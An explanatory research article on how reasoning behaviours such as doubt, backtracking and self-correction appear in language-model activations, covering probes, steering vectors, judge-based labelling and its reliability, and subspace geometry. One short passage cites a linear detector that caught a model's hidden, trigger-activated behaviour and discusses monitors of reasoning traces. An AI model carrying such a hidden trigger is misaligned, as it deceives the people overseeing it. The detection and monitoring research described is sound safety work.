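# How reasoning behaviours such as uncertainty and self-correction are represented in language model activations

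## Reasoning traces, activations and what separate subspaces would mean

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples. This working, called a reasoning trace, can run to thousands of words. In it, models calculate, but they also express doubt, re-examine earlier steps, switch approaches and eventually settle on an answer. Researchers call these recurring moves reasoning behaviours. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) compared five smaller models that DeepSeek had derived from R1 with five ordinary models on 100 tasks. The reasoning models wrote about twice as many sentences (27.6 against 14.4 on average) and used a larger share of them to express uncertainty and to change approach.

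For each word of a reasoning trace, a model computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, which researchers can record and alter. Do a statement of doubt and a change of approach correspond to separate things in the activations, or to the same thing? "Separate" has at least three meanings here, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one meaning as evidence for another.

### An invented trace

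Suppose someone asks a model how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6. It might write:

1. There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, so the answer is 41.
2. I'm not completely sure about that.
3. Let me test one: 12 is a multiple of 4 and also of 6, so I have counted it twice.
4. Wait, adding the two counts can't work. I'll take out the numbers that are in both lists.
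5. There are 8 multiples of 12, and 25 + 16 − 8 = 33.
6. So the answer is 33.

In sentences 1 and 5, the model computes. Sentence 2 is uncertainty estimation, where the model states how sure it is. Sentence 3 is reflection, since the model re-examines an earlier step, and sentence 4 is backtracking, since it abandons the approach. Self-correction is the general term for noticing the error and revising. Sentences 1 and 6 are also answer proposals, the term Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) use in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* for places where the model could plausibly stop. The example is untypical in that more than four in five of the traces they sampled contained a single answer, which the model proposed repeatedly.

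### Residual stream, direction, subspace

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Along the way it keeps a running list of numbers for the token, the residual stream. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, the list has 2,048 entries. Each layer computes two updates and adds them to the list. The attention step brings in information from other tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each position on its own:

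new stream = old stream + attention update + MLP update

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the residual stream at any layer as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. The stream therefore works as a shared channel, and late layers can use what early ones wrote. Unless qualified, "activation" means the stream's vector at one token and one layer.

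Nothing in the residual stream singles out its individual entries, so there is no reason to expect any one of them to represent doubt. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction is a vector that gives each entry of the activation a weight, and projecting an activation onto it measures how much of that weighted combination is present.

In a stream with only two entries, the direction for doubt might be (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. If the activation at sentence 2 is (3, 4), its projection onto that direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If the activation at sentence 1 is (4, −3), its projection is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The two activations are equally long, so the projections differ only because the activation at sentence 2 points along the doubt direction, while the one at sentence 1 is perpendicular to it.

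A set of directions spans a subspace, which contains every vector one can build by scaling and adding them. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span a plane, and the projection of (2, 5, 7) onto that plane is (2, 5, 0). A behaviour such as uncertainty would need more than one direction if, say, doubt about the arithmetic and doubt about the method could vary independently. Researchers usually compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

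### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each entry of an activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights themselves form a vector, which defines a direction in activation space. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples, such as activations from sentences that express doubt and from sentences that don't.

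A successful probe shows that the information is present. As Barez and colleagues stress, it doesn't show that the model uses the information, which may be left over from earlier processing. The probe may also have picked up something that merely accompanies the property. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When researchers instead probed for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. The model represented the board by player rather than by colour. A probe for a reasoning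 behaviour could likewise fail because a person's label doesn't match how the model represents it.

In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activation during generation, or subtracts it, and lets the remaining layers run. In the two-entry example, adding twice the doubt direction to (4, −3) gives (5.2, −1.4), and the projection rises from 0 to 2. If the text then contains more doubt, that is evidence that the direction has causal influence. Venhoff and colleagues found that adding the vector for backtracking or uncertainty estimation produced more of that behaviour, and subtracting it produced less. However, steering may disturb several things at once, and a direction that works on one task may fail on another.

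A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. It learns the dictionary without behaviour labels, so it can find directions no one thought to look for.

### The assumption behind the tools

Most of these methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a concept corresponds to a direction, that the projection onto this direction measures the concept's strength, and that adding the direction strengthens the concept's effect on behaviour. The strong version applies this claim to every concept a model uses, the weak version only to some. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, and a substantial share of those they classified use the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing it. Lee and colleagues also list counterexamples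 to the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute because no single counterexample contradicts it. The hypothesis is best treated as a working assumption and checked for each behaviour.

A single direction is a poor fit for some concepts, such as days of the week. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations for each answer. The seven averages lay in order around a loop. When the researchers steered in a straight line from one day to another, they cut across the inside of the loop, and the model's predictions jumped between days that aren't neighbours. When they followed the loop, the predictions passed through the days in turn. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* notes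 that a curve or loop may also bend through more dimensions than the concept itself has. Degrees of confidence might well lie along such a curve, and a single direction would then fit them only roughly.

### Three ways of being distinct

The statement that doubt and backtracking are distinct inside a model could mean any of the following:

1. They are decodable: a probe can tell from the activation which of the two is under way.
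2. They are geometrically distinct: their directions or subspaces point different ways.
3. They are functionally distinct: changing one leaves the other alone.

The invented trace shows how two behaviours can be decodable without being geometrically distinct. Suppose the activations carry one relevant quantity along a single direction, such as the amount of trouble so far. Its value is 1 in sentence 1 (ordinary computing), 4 in sentence 2 (doubt) and 9 in sentence 4 (backtracking). A probe with cut-offs at 2.5 and 6.5 sorts the three sentences perfectly. Researchers extract a direction for a behaviour roughly by subtracting the activation for ordinary computing from the activation for that behaviour. Here that gives 3 units for doubt and 8 units for backtracking along the same direction, so the cosine between them is 1. A probe might also tell the sentences apart by superficial cues, such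 as the word "Wait" or their place in the trace.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes five steering vectors, each trained for a different character trait, including persistence, deference and risk calibration. All five mainly made the model more likely to act on its own. None affected its target trait more than it affected the others. For instance, the persistence vector affected autonomy more than twice as much as persistence. The vectors weren't interchangeable, since they differed in which tools they led the model to use, but they seem to have mostly captured the same disposition.

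Directions can also easily be geometrically distinct by chance. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that the cosine between two random directions with 2,560 to 4,096 entries averages 0, with a standard deviation of only 0.016 to 0.020. Almost any two unrelated vectors in a space that large are therefore nearly perpendicular. A cosine near zero rules out the single-direction account above, but it is not evidence of a special arrangement that keeps doubt and backtracking apart.

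Nor does being at right angles make two directions functionally distinct, because a later layer can let one affect the other. Suppose the stream in the earlier trace has three entries, with doubt as (1, 0, 0) and backtracking as (0, 1, 0), and a later layer adds to the second entry whatever amount of doubt exceeds 3. At the end of sentence 1 the activation is (1, 0, 7). Without steering, doubt is only 1, so the later layer adds nothing and the model stops at 41. If a researcher adds 5 units of doubt, the activation becomes (6, 0, 7). The reading for backtracking is still 0 at this layer, but the later layer then adds 3 to the second entry, giving (6, 3, 7), and "Wait" becomes a likely next word. Adding 5 units of backtracking instead leaves doubt unchanged. Doubt therefore affects backtracking but not the reverse, which can't be determined from the angle between the directions.

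In real models, steering one behaviour can change another even when their directions are nearly orthogonal. Cheng and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.028 between a direction for confidence and one for committing to an answer. Steering confidence still changed the probability of backtracking, while steering commitment had little effect on the model's reported confidence. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviours in three models answering everyday requests such as coding questions and complaints. In 33 to 50 per cent of the behaviour pairs they tested, steering one behaviour significantly changed the other. The cosine between steering directions explained at most 19 per cent of the variance in these effects. In one of the models, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing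 uncertainty made it less thorough. No symmetric measure of similarity, such as cosine, could have predicted this difference, because its value is the same whichever behaviour is steered.

Geometry still matters. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, adding 4 units of one immediately moves the reading on the other by 2 units, before any later layer has acted. Directions at right angles don't have this immediate effect on each other. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tested how much this helps by placing a sparse autoencoder in the middle of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, penalising overlap between the autoencoder's features and retraining the model around it. In a maths problem about a letter-writer named Mike, they swapped one feature for another, which changed Mike to Aquaman but left the arithmetic unchanged. Heavier penalties made such swaps cleaner.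 However, this result comes from a model retrained to reduce overlap, and the features overlapped more without the penalty.

A failed test of functional distinctness can also mislead. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) fed Llama-3.2-1B long series of random numbers, from which the model inferred their mean and spread. Activations for different means and for different spreads formed two curved shapes at right angles. Steering the mean in a straight line also widened the spread of the model's predictions, making it less certain about the next number. Steering along the curve removed much of this side effect. So when steering doubt also changes backtracking, the two may be linked, or the steering may have moved the activation into a region it never reaches without steering.

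Venhoff and colleagues found that their vectors for uncertainty estimation and backtracking had a moderate positive cosine similarity, unlike most other pairs. They still called the two fundamentally different mechanisms, based on their steering experiments. But those experiments measured how well each vector controlled its own behaviour. To show that the two are functionally distinct, they would also have to show that the uncertainty vector doesn't affect backtracking, and vice versa.

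Decodability is enough for some purposes, such as raising an alarm, where it hardly matters why the probe works. Barez and colleagues cite a simple linear detector that identified a model's hidden, trigger-activated behaviour almost perfectly without explaining it. A monitor for reasoning traces also needs an accurate label, because people will act on what they are told it detects. Cheng and colleagues noticed that traces occasionally end in resignation, with the model remarking on how long it has spent and giving an answer it doesn't sound sure of. Doubt is high at that point, but the model doesn't go on to revise its answer. If a monitor labelled as a doubt detector actually detected revision, it would not fire, and its users would mistake a guess for a confident answer.

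## How reasoning behaviours are labelled

To extract a direction for doubt, a researcher needs activations recorded while a model was expressing doubt, and others to compare them with. Because traces are so long, the researcher usually has another language model, called a judge, label the passages. The researcher divides each trace into units, writes a list of categories, and has the judge assign a category to each unit. Research groups use different units and categories, and these choices affect their results. If a list puts doubt and backtracking in one category, researchers cannot use its labels to test whether the two are separate.

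### Cutting the trace into units

The simplest way to divide a reasoning trace into steps is at line breaks. RISE, the method Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, splits a trace at each newline and uses the activation at the newline token to represent the whole step. This conveniently gives each step exactly one activation. However, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, inspected R1's traces by hand and found that line breaks don't consistently match units of thought.

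Sentences can also be too coarse a unit for labelling. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) split the sentence "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" in two, because the first half states a result and the second half plans a check. Venhoff and colleagues also allow a sentence to be split, but they let the judge, GPT-4o, decide where. It receives the whole trace and returns a copy with labels inserted.

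The labelled copy may not match the original response. In a worked example from Venhoff and colleagues, R1 solves a riddle about something with cities but no houses (a map). The labelled version contains several sentences that aren't in the printed response, including "That might be a stretch, though", the only one labelled as uncertainty estimation. Perhaps GPT-4o rewrote the text, or the two versions come from different runs. Either way, it would be worth removing the labels and checking that the remaining text matches the original. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, avoid the problem by fixing the sentence boundaries before the trace goes to the judges.

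Cheng and colleagues label only answer proposals. The sentence must contain an answer value, and a mere guess such as "Maybe the answer is 41" doesn't count. For maths problems, they find the proposals in stages:

1. A judge lists every distinct answer the model proposes anywhere in the trace, including those it later rejects.
2. A program attaches a numbered tag to each sentence that contains one of these answers.
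3. The judge reads the tagged trace and returns the numbers of the sentences that really are proposals.
4. If the judge didn't select the last tagged sentence, a person checks whether it should have.

For multiple-choice questions, the program instead tags sentences that contain an option letter. It needs special rules for "A" and "I", which are also English words.

The points where a model proposes an answer are a natural place to study whether it stops or continues reasoning, but much of its checking happens at other points. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues counted 19.1 checks per trace in the middle of the reasoning, compared with 6.1 checks of a final answer.

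### Choosing the categories

Venhoff and colleagues drew up their categories after reading 100 traces from R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o. Two of the six are uncertainty estimation and backtracking, which the invented trace illustrated. The other four are:

- **Initialising:** the model rephrases the task and gives its first thoughts.
- **Deduction:** it draws a conclusion from its current approach and assumptions.
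- **Adding knowledge:** it brings in facts from outside the problem.
- **Example testing:** it makes up an example or scenario to test its working hypothesis.

The paper's definition of uncertainty estimation covers statements of confidence as well as doubt, but the instructions to GPT-4o mention only uncertainty. GPT-4o therefore probably didn't apply the label to sentences like "I'm confident this is right", even though they fit the definition. The labels also don't include redoing a calculation, so a judge would have to label it as deduction or example testing.

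The reasoning models expressed doubt and backtracked more than the ordinary models did. A somewhat larger share of their sentences tested examples, and a smaller share added knowledge. The shares for initialising and deduction were similar in the two groups.

RISE has just three categories: reflection, backtracking and other. Zhang and colleagues describe reflection as re-examining earlier steps, but their instructions to the judge define it as a step "checking its previous reasoning process and stating its own uncertainty". Taken literally, this definition excludes confident checks and doubts that don't lead to a check. In practice the judge may well label both as reflection, and the category then mixes them. The judge also receives each step without the rest of the trace, so it can't distinguish a new "alternative" approach from one the model has already tried.

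By their count, an R1-derived model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 90.5 reflection steps and 35.5 backtracking steps per problem on 30 competition maths problems. On a set of logic questions, it averaged 35.6 and 5.4. Reflection was about 2.5 times as common as backtracking on the maths problems and more than 6 times as common on the logic questions.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) instead sorts the behaviours into eight categories. One of these, uncertainty management, covers expressions of confusion, re-evaluation and backtracking, while self-checking has its own category. The paper reports that probes distinguish the categories with high accuracy, but this can't show whether doubt and backtracking are represented differently, because both have the same label.

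Gjølbye and colleagues make finer distinctions among the behaviours that concern errors:

- Uncertainty monitoring is doubt that hasn't yet led to a change of strategy.
- Verification is checking a result, for example by substituting it back into the problem.
- Self-correction is finding and fixing a specific error.
- Strategy shifting is abandoning or replacing the approach.

The other two categories are restating the problem and breaking it into subgoals. The judges had to put every sentence into exactly one of the six categories, but none is meant for ordinary calculation.

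Two further schemes describe how the parts of a trace fit together. Marjanović and colleagues divide a trace into stages in which the model defines the problem, works through to a first answer (the "bloom" cycle), reconsiders in one or more "reconstruction" cycles, and makes a final decision. They used GPT-4o to label 400 traces with these stages and inspected the results. Doubts, checks and changes of approach can all occur within one reconstruction cycle, so the labels are too coarse for finding a separate activation direction for each behaviour.

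ReasoningFlow turns the trace into a graph. Each piece of text is a node with one of eight labels, and each arrow from an earlier node to a later one has one of 14 labels. An "uncertain" arrow runs from a statement to the remark that doubts it, a "verify" arrow from a statement to the plan to check it, and a "backtrack" arrow from one plan to its replacement. An "attack" arrow runs from a statement to a later one that contradicts or corrects it. The graph shows what the model doubted or replaced, which a label on a single sentence can't show. ReasoningFlow uses "reflection" to mean a judgement or feeling about an earlier step, such as "Looks good", rather than the act of re-examining it.

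### One passage under three schemes

The invented trace about multiples of 4 and 6 shows where the labelling schemes differ. The labels below are based on the written definitions, and a real judge might label unclear cases differently.

| Sentence | Venhoff and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | *Thought Anchors* |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure about that. | Uncertainty estimation | Reflection, or other | Uncertainty management |
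| Let me test one: 12 is a multiple of 4 and also of 6, so I have counted it twice. | Example testing | Reflection | Self-checking |
| Wait, adding the two counts can't work. I'll take out the numbers that are in both lists. | Backtracking | Backtracking | Uncertainty management |
| There are 8 multiples of 12, and 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. | Deduction | Other | Active computation |

Venhoff and colleagues give each of the first three rows a different label. RISE may group the doubt with the check, while *Thought Anchors* groups it with the change of approach. A researcher who averaged the activations for "reflection" under RISE and for "uncertainty management" under *Thought Anchors* would get two directions that both seem to be about doubt but come from different sentences. Individual labelling mistakes cause a similar but smaller problem, because each mislabelled sentence enters the average for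 the wrong behaviour.

### "Wait" as a proxy

Searching the model's text for a list of words, such as "Wait", takes less compute than any other way of labelling behaviours. It takes almost none even for millions of sentences, and it finds the exact token where the model wrote each word.

Researchers do not agree on what the word "Wait" indicates. Zhang and colleagues list "Wait" as a keyword for reflection and "Alternatively" as a keyword for backtracking. Cheng and colleagues count both as backtracking words, along with "But", "However", "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Another". Gjølbye and colleagues give "Wait, let me check" as an example of uncertainty monitoring. In the riddle about the map, GPT-4o labelled a sentence beginning "Wait, perhaps" as backtracking.

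Backtracking words are a fairly good sign that the model is about to continue rather than stop. Cheng and colleagues tested them on three models with 32 billion parameters. A backtracking word directly followed 52 to 62 per cent of the answer proposals that weren't the last in their trace, but no more than 2 per cent of those that were. For the earlier proposals, the rate rose with difficulty, from about 40 per cent in school-level maths problems to between 67 and 78 per cent in competition problems. But the word list missed 38 to 48 per cent of the cases in which the model went on to propose an answer again.

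The words are much weaker evidence that the model revised anything, since 84 to 89 per cent of those traces contained no second answer. Marjanović and colleagues show R1 working on a problem about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. It soon gets 3 bolts, then writes "Wait", "hold on" and "Alternatively" in turn, each time rereading the same phrase and getting 3 again. They call this rumination. A keyword search would count several self-corrections in this trace, although it contains no error.

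### How far the labellers agree

If two labellers give the same step different labels, at least one of them is wrong. Zhang and colleagues compared labels from GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the keyword list. Every pair agreed on more than 85 per cent of the steps, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o agreed on about 94 per cent.

These percentages are less reassuring than they look, because agreement is easy when one category dominates. If 90 per cent of steps were "other", a judge that gave every step that label without reading it would agree with a perfect judge 90 per cent of the time, but would miss every case of reflection or backtracking.

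Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two judges each label 90 per cent of steps as other, 6 per cent as reflection and 4 per cent as backtracking. If they assigned these labels at random, they would agree on 0.90² + 0.06² + 0.04², or about 81.5 per cent of the steps. An observed agreement of 85 per cent then gives a kappa of only 0.19, and 94 per cent gives 0.68. If the shares were 60, 25 and 15 per cent instead, chance agreement would be 44.5 per cent, and the same observed agreements would give kappas of 0.73 and 0.89. Zhang and colleagues report only the raw percentages, so their labels could be anywhere from mediocre to very good.

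Gjølbye and colleagues used three small language models as judges, from Google, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen team, and took the majority label for each sentence. They report a kappa of 0.72, which researchers conventionally describe as substantial agreement. The judges disagreed mostly about whether to label an admission of error as self-correction or strategy shifting. Anyone studying whether backtracking differs from other kinds of self-correction needs reliable labels for this distinction. The judges agreed more closely about how often each behaviour occurred in a problem, with an average rank correlation of 0.85. That is enough for comparing problems, but two judges can count the same number of corrections while labelling different sentences, and finding a direction in the activations depends on having the right sentences.

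ReasoningFlow offers the best evidence that people can apply a detailed scheme consistently. Four of its authors labelled 31 traces, with two labelling each trace independently. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.885 for the node labels and 0.919 for the arrows.

The figure for arrows covers 122,630 pairs of nodes, the great majority of which have no arrow. The automatically labelled graphs have between 1.3 and 2 arrows per node. At that density, only 2 or 3 per cent of pairs would be connected, and two people drawing arrows at random would agree on about 95 per cent of pairs. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, so 0.919 is high. But this figure pools all 14 arrow labels, and agreement on "backtrack" alone could be lower. One author had already divided the traces into units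 for everyone, so neither figure reflects disagreement about where a unit begins and ends.

Language models did worse on the same task. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines the share of a judge's labels that are right with the share of the correct labels it finds. The best models scored 0.865 for nodes and 0.646 for arrows. When the researchers instead corrected 30 automatically labelled traces by hand, the scores were 0.909 and 0.869. Part of that improvement may come from people leaving doubtful labels in place.

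Cheng and colleagues also compared their judge with people, using 60 traces from one of their three models. Its precision, the share of its selections that a person also chose, was 0.91 on maths and 0.87 on multiple choice, an average of 0.89. Its recall, the share of a person's selections that it found, was 0.79 on maths and 0.91 on multiple choice. They favoured precision because wrongly chosen sentences contaminate the data, while most traces contain more proposals than the team needed. The scores are probably slightly too high because the team had used the same 60 traces to refine the judge's instructions. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes missed or mislabelled behaviours, but give no error rate.

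### What the text leaves out

Even a perfect judge can label only what the model wrote, and a model may be unsure without saying so. Cheng and colleagues told their judge to reject proposals with an openly unconfident clause. When they asked the models how confident they were after each proposal, the answers still varied enough to divide into high and low confidence.

A model can also revise an answer without saying so. Suppose the invented trace went straight from "the answer is 41" to "25 + 16 − 8 = 33", without expressing doubt or writing "Wait". Venhoff and colleagues' scheme would label the second statement "deduction", and RISE would label it "other". ReasoningFlow could still record the revision with an "attack" arrow, because the two statements conflict. If the model had abandoned 41 before writing it down, labels on the text could not show the revision, and only the activations might.

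### Four measures of uncertainty

Because stated doubt is an incomplete guide, researchers also measure uncertainty in other ways. There are four common measures:

- **Stated doubt** is the uncertainty a reader finds in the wording of the trace. A judge can label sentences as doubtful or score how decisive they sound.
- **Verbalised confidence** is what the model reports when asked. Cheng and colleagues add "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" after a proposal and average the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If it gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.4, the result is 7.8.
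- **Token entropy** measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each token's probability. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47 bits.
- **Agreement across samples** is how often the model reaches the same result when it generates the text again.

Token entropy, agreement between sampled answers and stated confidence are different quantities. A model choosing between "so" and "therefore" has high token entropy but may not be uncertain about the answer. It can also give the same wrong answer in every sample, or report high confidence in an answer that appears in few of its samples.

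*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compares how decisive each step sounds, as scored by a judge, with three estimates of the model's internal confidence on the same traces. One estimate uses token probabilities, and another combines these with the model's final-layer activations. The third regenerates each sampled step ten times from the same starting point and counts how often the result is consistent with the original. Across steps, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.45 with token probabilities, 0.21 with the estimate that used activations and 0.16 with repeated samples, so how decisive a step sounds is a poor guide to whether the model would write something consistent with it again.

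Training can also change how decisive a model's text sounds without a matching change in its internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on reasoning traces, using graduate-level questions. The trained version's text contained far more hesitation and self-questioning, which lowered the decisiveness score from 0.80 to 0.46. But internal confidence rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79 when estimated from token probabilities and from 0.84 to 0.89 when estimated using activations. In a similar comparison with a Qwen model, the estimate from token probabilities fell, but by much less than decisiveness.

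However, stated doubt does correlate with errors. In the maths and science traces that Lee, Agarwal and colleagues labelled, 78 per cent of steps were correct when the reasoning model commented on them favourably, against 66 per cent when it expressed uncertainty and 46 per cent when it rejected them or expressed stronger doubt.

Two research groups can therefore each report a direction for "confidence" when they were looking for different things. Zhang and colleagues treat confidence as equivalent to low token entropy, and look for directions that reduce entropy. Cheng and colleagues use the word for the number a model reports when asked how confident it is. They also measured the entropy of the answer proposals and found no significant relationship between entropy and whether a proposal was the final one.

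## Extracting a direction for each behaviour and measuring how far they overlap

A researcher can compute a direction for each behaviour from labelled traces. The usual method, difference-in-means, takes the average activation where the behaviour occurs and subtracts the average over a comparison set. Venhoff and colleagues obtained their vectors for doubt and backtracking this way. The two vectors have a moderate cosine similarity, but its meaning depends on how they were extracted and how much they would have overlapped anyway.

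### From labelled passages to vectors

Venhoff and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. They gave the tasks to Llama-8B, Qwen-1.5B and Qwen-14B, three of the models derived from R1. The models always chose the most probable next token, and the researchers cut each response off at 1,000 tokens. That is short for a reasoning model, so the data probably lack revisions that come late in longer responses.

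From each passage that GPT-4o had labelled, the researchers took the activations of up to ten tokens, including the token just before the passage. A language model predicts each token from the activation at the previous one, so whatever leads it to write "Wait" must already be present one token earlier. For each behaviour c and each layer, they then computed

u(c) = average activation in passages labelled c − average activation over the whole dataset

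They averaged within each trace first and then across traces, so a trace with one doubtful sentence counts as much as a trace with twenty.

Including the behaviour itself in the comparison set makes the vector slightly shorter but doesn't change its direction. If the behaviour makes up a share p of the data, the overall average is p times the behaviour's average plus (1 − p) times the average of everything else. Subtracting this from the behaviour's average leaves (1 − p) × (behaviour average − average of everything else).

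Finally, they rescaled every vector to the length of the average activation at that layer. Suppose the average is (5, 3, 1) for doubtful passages and (3, 2, 1) for the whole dataset. The difference is (2, 1, 0), with length 2.24. The overall average has length 3.74, so the rescaled vector is about (3.35, 1.67, 0). Rescaling keeps the angles between vectors the same but makes the steering strengths comparable, and fairly large, since each vector is as long as the average activation.

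### Choosing a layer

This recipe gives one candidate vector per layer. To choose among them, a researcher could use activation patching, which replaces an activation during a run and records how the output changes. But every replacement needs a run of its own, and there are many passages and dozens of layers. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which some output quantity L changes as each entry of the activation changes:

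change in L ≈ u · (gradient of L at the original activation)

If u is (2, 1, 0), and L rises by 0.3 per unit of the first entry and falls by 0.1 per unit of the second, the estimated change in L is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all layers.

Venhoff and colleagues estimated how much adding each candidate vector just before the labelled passages would change the model's next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence from the original ones. They averaged the absolute values of these estimates and chose the layer with the highest average. They chose layer 12 for all four behaviours they steered in Llama-8B, and layers 15 to 18 in Qwen-1.5B. In Qwen-14B they chose layer 24 for adding knowledge and layer 29 for the others. They excluded the earliest layers of Llama-8B because the vectors there resembled the embeddings of particular tokens and would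 have captured words rather than behaviours.

The method as they describe it should give a score of zero at every layer, because KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so its gradient at the original activation is zero. Their published scores aren't zero, so the calculation must have differed from the description. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), an audit of steering methods, uses the correct approximation for small changes, in which the divergence grows with the square of the steering strength. The scores also measure only how much a vector changes the prediction of the next token, so a vector that merely disrupted the model would also score well. Testing the chosen layers requires checking whether steering at them produces the intended behaviour.

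### The steering results

Venhoff and colleagues tested the vectors on 50 new tasks. They left out initialising, which happens once at the start of a trace, and deduction, which every language model does. For each of the other four behaviours, they added or subtracted its vector while the model generated text, and measured the change in the share of tokens showing that behaviour. The vectors for example testing, backtracking and uncertainty estimation affected their behaviours in the same way across the models.

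In one printed example, Qwen-14B had to find the probability of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards. With the vector for adding knowledge applied, it spent longer on background before calculating. It named the four suits, counted the 39 cards that aren't hearts and explained why combinations matter when cards aren't put back.

These experiments compared steered text with unsteered text, but not with text steered by random vectors of the same length. Random vectors that long would surely change the text too, but they probably would not so regularly make a behaviour more common when added and less common when subtracted. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that each vector influences its own behaviour.

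### Does steering show that the mechanisms differ?

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Squaring the cosine between two vectors gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. A cosine of 0.4, for example, gives 16 per cent.

Venhoff and colleagues compared the vectors for initialising, deduction, adding knowledge, uncertainty estimation and backtracking in Llama-8B and Qwen-14B. Most pairs had low similarity, which they took as evidence that the behaviours have separate directions. The vectors for uncertainty estimation and backtracking were more similar in both models. They suggest this may be because expressions of uncertainty often come before a change of approach in the reasoning text, but they still inferred from their steering experiments that the two behaviours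 have different mechanisms.

To test this inference, suppose that it is wrong and the model has just one direction, for the amount of trouble, as in the earlier single-direction example. The vectors for doubt and backtracking would then be two estimates of the same direction, and adding either would make both behaviours more common. The two accounts predict the following:

| Vector added | Behaviour measured | If there is one mechanism | If there are two separate mechanisms |
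|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Doubt | Rises | Rises |
| Doubt | Backtracking | Rises | Little change |
| Backtracking | Doubt | Rises | Little change |
| Backtracking | Backtracking | Rises | Rises |

Only the second and third rows distinguish the accounts, and Venhoff and colleagues report only the first and fourth, as Cheng and colleagues also point out. The remaining evidence is the moderate cosine between the estimated directions. Two perfect estimates of a single direction would have a cosine of 1, but imperfect estimates of it would have a lower one, so a moderate cosine does not by itself show that the underlying directions differ.

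A stronger test would split the doubt vector into a component along the backtracking vector and a component perpendicular to it. If the cosine between the two vectors were 0.4, these components would have 0.4 and 0.92 of the doubt vector's length. If steering with the perpendicular component alone increased doubt without increasing backtracking, that would be good evidence for two mechanisms.

The low similarities also need careful interpretation. In Qwen-14B, the vector for adding knowledge comes from five layers earlier than the vectors for doubt and backtracking. The model may represent the same thing along somewhat different directions at different layers, which would lower the cosine similarity even between related behaviours.

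### Comparing subspaces with principal angles

If a behaviour needs several directions, one cosine isn't enough to compare it with another behaviour. Principal angles compare the subspaces that the directions span. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on, giving as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions.

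These pairs can be computed directly, without a search. Let the columns of the matrix A form an orthonormal basis for the first subspace, meaning perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span it, and let the columns of B do the same for the second. Any unit vector in the first subspace is Aa for some unit vector a, and any in the second is Bb for some unit vector b. The cosine between them is aᵀ(AᵀB)b. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) derives that the largest value of this cosine is the largest singular value of AᵀB. The other singular values are the cosines of the remaining angles.

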